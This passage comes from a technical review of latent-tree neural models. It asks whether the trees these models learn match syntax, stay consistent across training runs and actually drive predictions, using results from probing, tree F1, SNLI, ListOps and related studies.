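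Parley trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read the tree's hidden symbols from the transformer's vectors. The transformer learned in distinct stages, at first using only the last few words, and each later improvement coincided with another hidden symbol becoming readable. By about the middle layer of six- and twelve-layer transformers, the probes could read the highest of the three symbols tested. The later layers gradually improved the prediction, much as an outside pass would.

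When all the sentences had trees of the same shape, a three-layer transformer was enough, and its layers matched the levels of the grammar. When the shapes varied, Parley couldn't get three layers to reach the best possible score, which fits the idea that finding the right tree takes additional computation. But a probe only shows that a symbol can be read from the network, and Parley didn't alter the symbols inside the network to see whether the prediction changed.

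The grammars are also much more regular than English. Every word is the same number of levels below the root, and no symbol can contain another of its own kind, whereas an English clause can contain another clause. Parley and colleagues name the uniform depth as a limitation of their work.

### The evidence from real text

Results for natural language are weaker. Murty and colleagues' third task used questions people wrote about US geography. Only one of the two transformers became more tree-like during training. The transformers' trees also didn't steadily approach the correct ones, whereas they had on the artificial languages.

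Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, cite many earlier studies that found syntactic information in the attention weights and vectors of language models. Such findings show that a model represents some grammar, but not that it combines words in the order of a parse tree. StructLens itself extracts a tree from each layer of a language model without using any grammar. It calculates the similarity of two vectors as

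$$A_{i,j} = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert}$$

and links each word piece to the most similar one before it. The links always form a tree, because every piece except the first has exactly one parent.

Sakajo and colleagues applied this to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 on exam questions and news articles. They found that connected parts of the tree covered an unbroken stretch of text most often in the middle layers, and less often when they shuffled the text. In OLMo 2, a model with public training checkpoints, short stretches appeared early in training and longer ones later. These models date from 2024 and have seven or eight billion parameters, so current models may be organized differently. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) uses the same kind of tree to compare layers and models.

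The middle-layer pattern resembles Parley's result, but StructLens measures something different. A tree that links every word to the one before it would get the highest score for unbroken stretches, even though it contains no information about phrases. Vectors can also be similar for reasons unrelated to grammar. In the running review, StructLens might link "moving" to "funny" because both are words of praise, but no constituent consists of just those two words.

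## Do the learned trees look right?

A tree that joins "moving" to "funny" looks wrong to English readers, even if it describes a network accurately. Researchers have checked the plausibility of latent trees in four main ways. They have compared the trees with ones produced by linguists or a conventional parser, checked whether a retrained model builds the same trees, tested whether the trees pick out phrases that people have marked, and read through examples.

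### Counting shared constituents

The usual measure is tree F1. It compares the set $A$ of constituents in the model's tree with the set $B$ in a reference tree, leaving out single words:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}, \qquad F_1 = 100 \times \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision, $P$, is the share of the model's constituents that are also in the reference tree. Recall, $R$, is the share of the reference tree's constituents that the model found. Suppose the reference tree for the running review is [[not funny] [but moving]] and the model builds [[[not funny] but] moving]:

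| Reference tree | Model's tree | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| not funny | not funny | yes |
| but moving | not funny but | no |
| whole review | whole review | yes |

Two of the three constituents match, so precision and recall are both 2/3 and the F1 is 67. Some researchers don't count the constituent that spans the whole sentence, because every tree contains it. Excluding it here would lower the score to 50.

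A binary tree's highest possible F1 is often below 100. A conventional parser may treat the review as one phrase with three parts, "not funny", "but" and "moving", so its tree has only two constituents, "not funny" and the whole review. A binary tree over four words always has three constituents, so even the best one has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 80.

Any two trees over the same sentence are likely to share some structure, so the lowest plausible score is above zero. The standard reference is the Penn Treebank, a collection of Wall Street Journal articles that linguists parsed by hand. *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on this treebank, trivial trees that always branch right get an F1 of 39.5, while those that always branch left get 8.7. A model can therefore get a respectable score in English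 just by tending to branch right.

A model's self F1 is the same calculation applied to two training runs of that model. If it is low, the tree a reader sees depends partly on the random initialization. A high self F1 doesn't show that the trees are informative, because a model that builds a balanced tree for every sentence gets a perfect score.

### Trees learned from inference labels

Williams and colleagues used both comparisons on RL-SPINN, which learns from rewards when to shift and reduce, and ST-Gumbel, which repeatedly merges the best pair. They rebuilt the two models in one codebase and trained them on SNLI and MultiNLI, which together have just under a million sentence pairs. MultiNLI is a similar inference dataset to SNLI, but its sentences are longer and come from more varied sources. They trained each model five times, with different starting points and training settings.

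For comparison, they trained a model with the same composer as ST-Gumbel to imitate a conventional parser, the Stanford Parser. They gave other models random or balanced trees. Most models came in two versions, with and without a GRU. The GRU, a sequence network similar to an LSTM, mixes information between the words before the composer combines them.

| Model | Accuracy on MultiNLI | F1 on Penn Treebank | Self F1 | F1 with left-branching trees |
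|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-Gumbel, with GRU | 69.5 | 19.0 | 49.9 | 32.6 |
| ST-Gumbel, without GRU | 67.5 | 22.8 | 41.2 | 30.8 |
| RL-SPINN, with GRU | 67.3 | 13.2 | 92.7 | 95.0 |
| RL-SPINN, without GRU | 67.4 | 13.1 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Trained to parse, with GRU | 68.1 | 54.3 | 73.2 | 19.2 |
| Random trees, with GRU | 68.0 | 21.3 | 32.6 | 27.9 |
| Balanced trees, with GRU | 68.2 | 21.3 | 100.0 | 21.7 |

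The accuracies are for the best of the five runs, and the F1 scores are averages.

ST-Gumbel was the most accurate tree model, but its trees resembled those of the Penn Treebank no more than random trees did. The treebank contains news, which none of the models had trained on, and even the model trained to parse scored only 54.3. But unfamiliar text doesn't explain ST-Gumbel's result. On sentences from MultiNLI itself, its F1 against the Stanford Parser's trees was 23.7 with the GRU and 27.5 without, compared with 27.0 for random trees and 70.5 for the model trained to parse.

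Two runs of ST-Gumbel with the GRU shared about half of their constituents. This is more than chance, so the model had learned some regular patterns. But on average, about half of the phrases in one run's tree would be gone after retraining.

RL-SPINN was very consistent, but only because it had settled on left-branching trees. Even its worst runs were above 92 per cent left-branching by this measure. The original model of Yogatama and colleagues was less extreme, with an F1 of 41.4 against left-branching trees and 41.7 against parser trees on SNLI. Williams and colleagues could also get less extreme trees by adjusting the training settings. They chose the settings for their main experiments by accuracy alone, and the trivial left-branching trees evidently did not reduce it.

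The choice of tree seems to matter less when a GRU has already passed information between the words. With the GRU, a model given the Stanford Parser's trees reached 68.2 per cent accuracy, the same as with balanced trees and almost the same as with random ones. An ordinary LSTM with no tree reached 69.1 per cent. Without the GRU, accuracy fell to 67.6 per cent with the parser's trees and to 66.2 per cent with random ones.

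ST-Gumbel's trees were also unusually shallow. The average word was 4.1 steps below the top, compared with 3.9 in a balanced tree and 5.7 in the Stanford Parser's trees. Williams and colleagues suggest that shallow trees may be easier to learn from because each word passes through fewer compositions. That advantage could lead training to favor shallow trees regardless of what their phrases mean.

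### The habits behind the trees

Williams and colleagues then looked for patterns in the trees. ST-Gumbel with the GRU joined the first two words of a sentence 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random trees and 28 per cent for the SPINN parser. Joining them is right when a sentence starts with "the dog", but the model also wrongly produced the constituent "Kings frequently". It joined the last two words about as often, which usually meant attaching a full stop to the word before it.

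The model handled negation more sensibly. With the GRU, it joined a negator to the next word in about 67 per cent of cases, and some runs without the GRU did so in over 90 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for random trees. This is correct for "not funny", but it turns "not at all" into [not at] all, where "not at" has no clear meaning. The model also handled articles and prepositions inconsistently, and it produced constituents such as "discussed the" and "we briefly".

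These habits make a single example weak evidence that the model has learned syntax. In "not funny but moving", "not funny" pairs a negator with the word it negates, but it is also the first two words, and "but moving" is the last two. ST-Gumbel could build the tree a linguist would want by grouping words by position, without having learned anything about "but".

Other latent-tree models have done little better. Maillard and Clark found that trees from two runs of their models agreed with each other more than random trees do, but matched the Stanford Parser's trees at or below chance. The survey *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022) similarly concludes that latent trees across the field capture shallow units at best. The detailed tests here all used inference tasks, and sentiment classification might more directly reward grouping "not" and "but" correctly.

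### How the semantic tree gets its shape

Jiang and colleagues don't rely on the sentence label alone, but add a lexicon loss for the labels of words and a parser loss for their grouping. They removed these in turn and measured accuracy and tree F1 on SST-2:

| Training | BiLSTM accuracy | BiLSTM tree F1 | BERT accuracy | BERT tree F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 87.52 | | 92.25 | |
| With grammar | 87.10 | 21.38 | 91.32 | 9.56 |
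| With grammar and lexicon loss | 87.59 | 21.04 | 91.82 | 12.28 |
| With grammar and parser loss | 86.77 | 55.04 | 91.93 | 51.05 |
| With grammar and both losses | 88.03 | 46.85 | 92.31 | 50.94 |

The ceiling for tree F1 is 77.19, the score of the Berkeley parser's own trees after conversion to binary form.

When only the grammar and the sentence labels shaped the trees, BERT's trees had almost nothing in common with the parser's, with an F1 of 9.56. The score is so low that the trees may have had a regular but unhelpful shape, such as branching to the left, though Jiang and colleagues don't report the shapes. The hand-written rules didn't prevent this mismatch because polarity propagation works with any bracketing.

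Accuracy also fell below that of the plain encoder. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the model had too little information about function words, so it mislabelled them and the mistakes spread up the tree. The lexicon loss recovered some of the accuracy for both encoders, which fits this explanation, but it didn't change the shape of the trees much.

The parser loss accounts for more than half of the final F1, and for about three quarters with BERT. The reference trees in this test also come from the Berkeley parser, so the score mainly measures how well the model has learned to imitate that parser. It isn't evidence that a model learns to identify phrases by classifying film reviews. The reference trees may also contain errors, because no linguist checked them.

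A closer match to the parser did not always improve accuracy. For the BiLSTM, adding the lexicon loss to the parser loss lowered tree F1 by about eight points but raised accuracy from 86.77 to 88.03 per cent. Jiang and colleagues then varied the weight of the parser loss and plotted accuracy against tree F1. For both encoders, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as the trees became more like the parser's, so the best trees for their classifier were only partly syntactic. The trend is rough, and all the accuracies in the table for one encoder lie within about 1.3 points of each other.

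They contrast this with the finding of Williams and colleagues that useful trees need not resemble syntax at all, and suggest that their grammar explains the difference. An untagged composer can adapt to any tree, whereas a rule like D P → N only works if the tree joins the negator directly to the phrase it negates. This explanation is reasonable, but the experiment changes only the weight of the parser loss and doesn't compare the grammar with an untagged composer.

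Tree F1 also ignores the labels, which are the main advantage of a semantic tree. A tree with "funny" labeled as a negator would score the same as one with it labeled as positive. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank already has human ratings for the phrases in these sentences, but Jiang and colleagues didn't compare their positive and negative nodes with those ratings or ask anyone to judge the explanations. The rest of their evidence for plausibility is a few example trees, including one with a negation inside a contrast, as in the running review. The examples look right, but Jiang and colleagues selected them.

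### Finding phrases that people had marked

Hu and colleagues used people's judgements more directly. They took datasets in which annotators had marked the words of a request that name, for example, a city, a director or a type of food. They hid the positions of these spans and trained their model only on the sentences and the set of labels in each. They then checked whether the label tree put each label on the right words.

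The score is again an F1, but it counts words instead of constituents. A predicted word is correct only if it lies in a marked span with the same label. If people had marked "nonstop" and the model chose "should be nonstop" with the same label, recall would be 100%, precision would be about 33% and the F1 would be 50.

The main competitor was integrated gradients, applied to a BERT classifier. It gives every word a score for each label, and the words above a threshold form the answer. Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of blank input, zero vectors and BERT's mask symbol. The table shows the better of the two for each dataset, next to the best version of the label tree. That version uses the top-down encoder and doesn't let two separate phrases supply the same label. The researchers grouped the sentences by the average length of their marked spans.

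| Dataset | Method | All | Short spans | Medium spans | Long spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (ATIS) | Integrated gradients | 56.62 | 57.42 | 46.15 | 18.46 |
| | Label tree | 42.01 | 42.28 | 38.69 | 34.95 |
| Film queries | Integrated gradients | 57.19 | 60.07 | 55.79 | 34.36 |
| | Label tree | 57.82 | 56.54 | 58.87 | 59.82 |
| Film trivia | Integrated gradients | 47.69 | 38.63 | 45.27 | 50.83 |
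| | Label tree | 70.83 | 45.92 | 64.32 | 77.73 |
| Restaurants | Integrated gradients | 50.10 | 51.06 | 50.11 | 37.73 |
| | Label tree | 52.52 | 49.14 | 54.67 | 44.27 |

The label tree did clearly worse on flights, about the same on film queries, slightly better on restaurants and 23 points better on film trivia. Span length accounts for much of this, because a single tree node can cover a long description. In the flight data, 96 per cent of sentences are in the group with the shortest spans, typically a city or a time. In the trivia data, 35 per cent are in the group whose spans average more than five words.

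Hu and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients gets worse as spans get longer. That holds for three of the datasets, but on film trivia the method's score rose with length, from 38.63 to 50.83. In the other three, the long-span groups contain at most 1.65 per cent of the sentences. The evidence that the tree does better on long phrases therefore comes mostly from one dataset.

Integrated gradients used a threshold chosen on the test data, which gave it an unfair advantage over the label tree, which needs no threshold. The label tree still won on film trivia, and its loss on flights might have been smaller in a fair comparison. However, the basic label tree, without the top-down encoder or the restriction on repeated labels, lost on three of the four datasets and scored only 35.30 on flights. The better version finds the right words more often, but each of its labels no longer describes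 its phrase alone.

The attention baseline from Hu and colleagues' accuracy tests helps explain the trivia result. Here it picks the phrase with the highest attention weight for each label. It scored 61.77 on film trivia, well above integrated gradients, which suggests that much of the benefit there may come simply from choosing a whole phrase. But it scored below 15 on the other three datasets, so how the label tree assigns labels clearly matters too.

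For the flight data, Hu and colleagues point out that the tree's phrases tend to be longer than the annotators', and that several of them are reasonable. They consider names a fairer test because names have clear boundaries, whereas annotators could as easily have marked "in the afternoon" as "afternoon". Swapping the labels of the departure and destination cities, which nearly always occur together in this dataset, is a more serious problem because it is an error however the spans are marked.

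Agreement with the annotators measures only plausibility. A classifier could reasonably use the word "to" to recognize a destination. If integrated gradients then gave "to" a high score, it would do worse on this test even though it described the classifier correctly. The two methods also explain different classifiers, so the comparison can't separate the quality of an explanation from the behaviour of the model it explains. None of these datasets concerns sentiment, so the test doesn't show whether the label on a phrase like "not funny" would be right.

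### How well parsers learn from raw text

Hu and colleagues' trees come from a parser that learned mostly from raw text, and this kind of parser has improved considerably. Yamaki and colleagues list results on the Penn Treebank:

| Trees | F1 |
|---|---|
| Always left-branching | 8.7 |
| Always right-branching | 39.5 |
| Fast-R2D2, the parser in Hu and colleagues' classifier | 57.2 |
| Yamaki and colleagues, from raw text | 64.6 |
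| Yamaki and colleagues, with paraphrases | 68.1 |
| Best possible binary trees | 84.3 |

Their own model uses the inside algorithm to learn a probabilistic grammar with thousands of unnamed symbols. For the best result, they also used paraphrases from a large language model. Training rewards trees that contain word sequences characteristic of a sentence's paraphrases, because these sequences are likely to be meaningful units.

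Unlike ST-Gumbel, these parsers score far above the trivial baselines, which suggests that raw text contains much more information about phrases than task labels do. Their scores shouldn't be compared directly with those of Williams and colleagues, because the evaluations differ. For example, Kemal and Lieck cite an F1 of 55.7 for the earlier model DIORA on Wall Street Journal text, where right-branching trees scored 16.5, but Yamaki and colleagues report 39.5 for right-branching trees after removing punctuation. DIORA's score should therefore be compared with the 16.5 baseline, not the 39.5 one.

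The results are also less encouraging outside English. Yamaki and colleagues tuned their model's settings on English, and across ten other languages it averaged 46.4, with a low of 33.7 for Basque.

Five runs of Yamaki and colleagues' model had nearly the same F1 in English, but their trees may still have differed, since two runs could reach 68 with different mistakes. Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025), in *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, checked agreement between runs directly. They took three newer models that learn sentence structure while predicting words, and trained each one three times on about 100 million word pieces of English. The structures varied substantially between runs of every model. For GPST, which builds constituent trees, F1 against left-branching trees was 16.4 in one run, 29.9 in another and 39.8 in the third, although the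 runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

Even the choice of reference trees can change a model's score. Arps and colleagues converted a conventional parser's trees to binary form in two ways, one branching to the left and the other to the right. The same trees from one run of GPST scored 42.6 against the left-branching version and 38.0 against the right-branching version.

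Kemal and Lieck show a deeper problem with having only one reference tree. In their artificial grammar, 63 per cent of the word sequences have more than one valid tree. Their final models had an average F1 of 78 against the tree that generated each sentence, but 98 against the closest valid tree, so most of the apparent errors were valid alternatives. They could calculate this because the grammar has only 19 words and the sentences are short. They make no claim about natural text, for which nobody can list all the valid trees.

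A Transformer designed to group words into phrases can still group them wrongly. Ginn (2024), in *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency*, studied a variant of BERT whose attention is biased towards words in the same constituent, and whose constituents grow from layer to layer. After pretraining it on 51 million word pieces, Ginn extracted trees for thousands of simple artificial sentences. In sentences like "the dogs run", the model joined "the" to "dogs" 93 per cent of the time. But when an adjective came between the article and the noun, it joined the article to the adjective 82 per cent of the time, as in [[the happy] dog]. Ginn suspects that the model was just joining the first two words, a tendency Williams and colleagues had also found in ST-Gumbel. The model kept a relative clause together in only about 5 per cent of cases.

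The model's preferences were also very weak, since its probabilities for where to divide a sentence hardly differed from one word to the next. The tree design helped little on a task that should have needed it, detecting errors like "the dogs that chase the cat runs". On sentences with much deeper nesting than in training, the pretrained tree model had an F1 of 57.4, compared with 54.6 for ordinary pretrained BERT and 56.1 for a version of BERT without any pretraining. These are poor results for one way of adding trees to attention, and they don't apply to Fast-R2D2, which composes each phrase from its parts and has done much better on the Penn Treebank.

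### Is syntax the right standard?

A low tree F1 counts against an explanation only if the explanation should match the reference tree, and there are good reasons to doubt that it should. Williams and colleagues got no better accuracy with parser trees than with balanced ones, and the 2022 survey lists several studies in which a parser's trees made a model worse at its task. Jiang and colleagues' classifier did best with trees that differed somewhat from the parser's. A tree that suits sentiment classification may well group words differently from one drawn by linguists to describe English in general.

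Williams and colleagues accept that the Penn Treebank's grammar is probably not the best for any particular task, but they argue that its basic units are more than a convention. "With horror" is a constituent partly because it can answer the question "How did the students react?" ST-Gumbel instead grouped "the students acted with", which can't answer any question. If each constituent is supposed to contribute to the sentence's meaning, then a tree containing "we briefly" implies that the sentence is about people who are brief.

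This argument is stronger for explanations than for accuracy. A composer can get useful vectors from "we briefly" and may predict very well. But a reader who sees that constituent in an explanation can't work out what it contributes, so the tree fails to explain the prediction even if the model used it.

Tree F1 is a poor guide to whether this has happened, because it treats all constituents as equally important. Suppose the reference tree for "the film is not funny" is [[the film] [is [not funny]]], and two models build different trees:

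| Tree | F1 | Verdict by the semantic grammar |
|---|---|---|
| [[[the film] is] [not funny]] | 75 | negative |
| [[the film] [[is not] funny]] | 75 | positive |

Each tree has one constituent that isn't in the reference. The first tree groups "the film is", which is unusual but harmless, because all three words are neutral and "not" still combines with "funny". The second tree groups "is not". Jiang and colleagues' grammar has no rule for joining a neutral word to a negator, so it can build this tree only by treating "not" as neutral too. If "funny" keeps its positive label, the negation is lost and the classification is wrong.

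## Does the prediction depend on the tree?

Grouping "is not" in "the film is not funny" produces a wrong prediction only if the classifier uses that grouping. Latent-tree classifiers seem to guarantee that it does, on the argument that they compute the prediction through the tree. The tree would then be faithful by construction and wouldn't need the testing that a post-hoc explanation needs. Hu and colleagues call their classifier self-interpretable, and Jiang and colleagues call theirs self-explanatory.

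*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) counts an explanation of a network's internal state as faithful when the state actually plays the role the explanation gives it in producing the output. Applied to the tree for the running review, this standard requires that joining "not" to "funny" helps produce the verdict, and that a "negative" label on that phrase describes what the phrase contributes. This can fail if the model reaches its verdict by another route, if it used trees other than the one shown, or if every tree would have given the same answer.

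### Using a tree without needing it

The last of these problems can arise even in a model with a single tree and no other route. Suppose that training sets a TreeLSTM's gates so that each parent keeps all of its children's memories and adds nothing new. Each parent's memory is then the sum of its children's memories, so the memory at the top is the sum over all the words. If "not", "funny", "but" and "moving" have memories of −0.4, +0.2, +0.1 and +0.8, the total is 0.7 in all five possible trees. This classifier would follow its tree at every step, but the tree would make no difference because the classifier would only be adding up word scores.

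A composer that handles negation well can't be this simple, but it might depend on the tree in some sentences and hardly at all in others. Nobody can tell which sentences are which by reading the weights, especially when the composer is a Transformer, as in Hu and colleagues' model.

The Tree Transformer is a real network whose tree component did very little. Each layer multiplies the attention between two words by the probability that they belong to the same constituent. If each word were equally likely to be joined to either neighbour, the formulas would give adjacent words a probability of 50 per cent in the first layer, 75 in the second and 87.5 in the third. Ginn measured values very close to these after pretraining, and judged the network essentially identical to an ordinary transformer from the fourth layer up. The regular patterns in its trees therefore came from a component that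 barely affected the computation.

Hu and colleagues' basic model rules out several other ways for a prediction to depend on something the tree doesn't show, because it predicts from a single tree and computes each phrase's vector without outside context. Its classification loss also doesn't affect the parser's choice of tree, so training doesn't push the parser to encode the answer in the tree's shape, the way a selector can encode it in its choice of words. But when the top node has a label, the labels below it still don't affect the prediction.

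### A direct route to the verdict

Jiang and colleagues' classifier has a more obvious route around the tree, which appears when one writes out the total weight of a verdict $A$ at the top of the chart:

$$\alpha(A) = \sum_{BC \to A}\;\sum_{k} e^{\,r(BC \to A) + \ell(A, x) + g(x)}\;\alpha(B_{0k})\;\alpha(C_{kT})$$

The label score $\ell(A, x)$ measures how well the verdict suits the whole sentence $x$, and $g(x)$ is the span score for the whole sentence. Neither depends on the rule or on the split $k$, so both factor out of the sums. The span score is also the same for P and N, so it cancels when the model turns the weights into probabilities. That leaves

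$$p(A \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,\ell(A,x) + u(A,x)}}{\sum_{B \in \{P, N\}} e^{\,\ell(B,x) + u(B,x)}}, \qquad u(A,x) = \log \sum_{BC \to A}\;\sum_{k} e^{\,r(BC \to A)}\,\alpha(B_{0k})\,\alpha(C_{kT})$$

The term $u$ contains everything that comes up through the smaller phrases. The term $\ell$ is a weighted sum of the entries of one vector, the average of all the word vectors in the encoder's top layer. By itself, $\ell$ would be an ordinary sentence classifier with no grammar. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe $\ell$ as pattern recognition and $u$ as sentiment composition.

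In the invented scores for "not funny but moving", the direct score $\ell$ is 0.9 for positive and 0.4 for negative, and the score from the phrases, $u$, is 3.9 for positive and 1.8 for negative. Positive therefore leads by 2.6, with 2.1 from the phrases and 0.5 from the direct score, which gives the earlier probability of 0.93. Raising only the direct score for negative, from 0.4 to 4.4, changes the prediction to negative with a probability of 0.80, although every score below the top of the tree stays the same.

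The displayed tree has to match the verdict, so it changes too, to [[[not funny] but] moving]. A reader would conclude that "but" had given priority to "not funny", when the direct score had determined the verdict. The tree and the verdict always agree, so their agreement isn't evidence that one produced the other.

The training losses don't limit how much of the decision comes from the direct score $\ell$. The one constraint, a weak one, is that the same weights score the label P on every phrase, so the model can't tune them for whole sentences alone. Jiang and colleagues' ablations remove the extra losses and replace the grammar but keep $\ell$, so its actual share is unknown.

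### What the encoder already knows

Removing the direct score wouldn't confine the decision to the tree, because the word vectors already contain information from the whole sentence. The model could compute its prediction in the encoder, give "moving" the matching label, and pass that label to the top of the tree through neutral words.

Jiang and colleagues warn that BERT might put all the polarity on its summary marker, [CLS], which would be an extreme version of this. Their lexicon loss makes that harder because it pushes "funny" towards a positive label, which the grammar can't cancel once assigned. In a review that consists only of "not funny", a negative marker would then have to combine with a positive "funny", but no rule joins a plain N to a plain P. The marker can still determine the review's label when it agrees with the polar words, or when the review has no polar words from the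 lexicon.

The loss protects function words less. It trains only each word's first label, so the model can label "not" as a negator, which satisfies the loss, and then make it neutral in the label-cancelling layer. The tree would at least show this cancellation.

### One tree on display, many in the sum

The displayed semantic tree is only one of the many that contribute to the verdict, and in a long sentence its share can be very small. Take a ten-word sentence in which "funny" is positive and the other nine words are neutral. All 4,862 bracketings lead to a positive verdict. Even if one of them scored 5 points higher than each of the others, it would have only

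$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 4861} \approx 0.03$$

or 3 per cent of the probability. This case is fairly harmless, because all the trees trace the verdict to the same word and disagree only about grouping.

Trees that give the same label can also differ in how they derive it. Suppose that the natural tree for "not funny but moving", which represents both the negation and the contrast, has a probability of 0.25 and gives a positive label. Five other trees, one for each bracketing, also give a positive label, but they treat "moving" as positive and the other three words as neutral. Each has a probability of 0.10. Trees that give a negative label have the remaining 0.25. The classifier predicts positive with a probability of 0.75 and shows the reader the natural tree because it is the most probable one. But two-thirds of that 0.75 comes from trees that treat "not funny" as neutral.

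The output could show this by including the probability of each labelled phrase, summed over all the trees with the chosen verdict. Trees that label "not funny" as negative would account for a third of the total probability of those trees. The calculation needs no new method, since training already uses such probabilities to compute gradients.

### Ten tasks with uninformative trees

A prediction could bypass its tree by these routes. Researchers have also tested the separate question of whether using a particular tree improves accuracy on a task. Williams and colleagues had already found that unsyntactic trees did little harm to accuracy on inference, and Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, extended the comparison to ten tasks.

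They gave a TreeLSTM five kinds of tree: trees from a conventional parser, latent trees from Choi and colleagues' ST-Gumbel model, and left-branching, right-branching and balanced trees. They built the balanced trees by repeatedly cutting the text in half. This happens to give the natural tree for "not funny but moving", but not for "simply not funny but moving", where it groups "simply not" and leaves "funny" outside.

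The table shows averages over five runs for the versions in which a bidirectional LSTM reads the sentence before the model applies the tree. The first seven rows are accuracies, and the last three are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference text.

| Task | Latent | Parser | Balanced | Left | Right | No tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 91.8 | 92.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
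| Amazon reviews, 2 classes | 88.1 | 88.0 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 | 87.8 |
| Amazon reviews, 5 classes | 49.7 | 49.6 | 49.7 | 48.9 | 49.4 | 49.2 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 98.7 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 98.7 |
| Relation between two nouns | 69.2 | 68.6 | 69.6 | 67.7 | 68.7 | 67.4 |
| Inference (SNLI) | 82.9 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Missing conjunction | 53.7 | 53.4 | 54.0 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 53.3 |
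| Paraphrasing | 20.5 | 20.4 | 20.5 | 20.6 | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Translation into Chinese | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 21.6 | 23.1 | 21.3 |
| Reproducing the sentence | 75.3 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 72.9 | 80.4 | 67.0 |

A trivial tree had or tied for the best score on eight of the ten tasks. On the other two, the best trivial tree was 0.1 or 0.2 points behind. Sentiment was one of the tasks where the choice of tree mattered least, with half a point between the best and worst trees on two-class reviews.

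Context from the LSTM often mattered more than the tree. On SNLI, the five kinds of tree scored between 80.4 and 81.3 without the LSTM. Adding it raised each score by at least 1.5 points and narrowed the range to 82.6–82.9.

Shi and colleagues suggest that balanced trees do well because they are shallow. They tested this with random trees on the noun-relation, translation and reproduction tasks. At each step, their procedure cut a group of words in half with probability $\rho$, and otherwise split off the last word. Raising $\rho$ from 0 to 1 changed the trees from left-branching to balanced, and scores generally rose as the trees became shallower. Right-branching trees did best at generating text, probably because they keep a sentence's first words near the top, and the decoder has to produce those words first.

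They also let the classifier apply attention to all the words and phrases instead of using only the top vector. On the noun-relation task, every kind of tree they tested this way scored between 72.1 and 72.5, and so did the LSTM with no tree. Giving the classifier direct access to the words removed nearly all the differences in score between trees.

Given these results, a reader can't infer from a classifier's high accuracy on reviews that its tree grouped the words usefully, because a tree that ignores the words would probably have done about as well. But the results don't show that a trained classifier ignores its tree. Shi and colleagues trained and tested each network with the same kind of tree, so a composer trained on balanced trees could depend on them entirely and fail with any others. They also say they aren't calling parse trees useless.

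Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that how much the prediction depends on the tree varies with the task and with how the classifier uses the tree. They retrained a classifier that uses only the top vector, giving it a supervised parser's trees instead of its own. Its accuracy on film reviews fell only from 89.96 to 88.53 per cent, and its F1 on scheduling commands hardly changed, from 93.68 to 93.74. On CoLA, its correlation fell from 36.31 to 11.77. The label tree lost five points on scheduling after the same change, which makes sense because a label can't go on the right phrase if the tree doesn't contain it.

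Corro and Titov found that tree structure helped somewhat even on natural-language inference. When they removed the requirement that the links between words form a tree and kept the rest of the model and the training method the same, results on MultiNLI got worse. This shows that the constraint helped the model learn, but it doesn't show that any particular tree was necessary.

### Arithmetic that needs the right tree

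A model might learn poor trees because its task doesn't reward good ones, or because it can't learn good ones at all. Nangia and Bowman (2018), in *ListOps*, tried to separate these explanations with a task where the structure matters. Each example is a nested list of operations on single digits, such as

```
[MAX 2 9 [MIN 4 7 ] 0 ]
```

The inner list gives 4, and the largest of 2, 9, 4 and 0 is 9. The operations are maximum, minimum, median and the last digit of the sum. The answer is always a single digit, so this is classification with ten categories. There are 90,000 training examples and 10,000 test examples, each with a reference tree that the models don't receive. Every constituent in that tree is a single symbol or part of one list, so a composer never has to store more than one list at once, while a network that reads from left to right has to store every open list.

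| Model | Mean accuracy | Best accuracy | Mean tree F1 | Tree F1, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeLSTM with the correct trees | | 98.7 | | 100 |
| LSTM | 71.5 | 74.4 | | |
| RL-SPINN | 60.7 | 64.8 | 39.8 | 71.1 |
| ST-Gumbel | 57.6 | 61.0 | 44.5 | 57.3 |

With the correct trees, the TreeLSTM almost solved the task. RL-SPINN and ST-Gumbel, which had to learn their trees, did worse than an LSTM with no tree. Both models learned something about the structure, since their trees scored above the F1 of 24.2 that random trees get on this data. But two runs of the same model agreed with each other hardly more than random trees do. Nangia and Bowman suspect that the parser kept changing its strategy, which would have prevented the composer from adapting to any one strategy.

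The gap between 98.7 and 61.0 per cent shows that good trees matter here. Partly correct trees seem to help much less. Across four runs, RL-SPINN's tree F1 ranged from 18.5 to 71.1, while its accuracy had a standard deviation of only 2.6 points. Some answers are also easy to get with a wrong tree. In one example, RL-SPINN combined three operations before reaching any digits and still gave the correct answer, because all three operations were sums.

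Later models showed that a latent tree for this task can be learned. Havrylov and colleagues' model reached 99.2 per cent accuracy. Shen and colleagues' Ordered Memory reached 99.97 per cent, and its inferred trees had an F1 of 100. The composer was essential to this result, since accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent when Shen and colleagues replaced it with a simpler one and kept the stack.

Borisov, D'Iorio and Hyacinthe (2023), in *NeurIPS 2019 Reproducibility Challenge Ordered Memory Baselines*, confirmed the main result, with 99.93 per cent accuracy. When they trained the model on only 20,000 of the 90,000 examples, accuracy dropped to 61.15 per cent. On another version of the task, with three additional operations, 20,000 examples were enough for 97.8 per cent accuracy. Learning the tree can therefore take many examples, even on artificial data.

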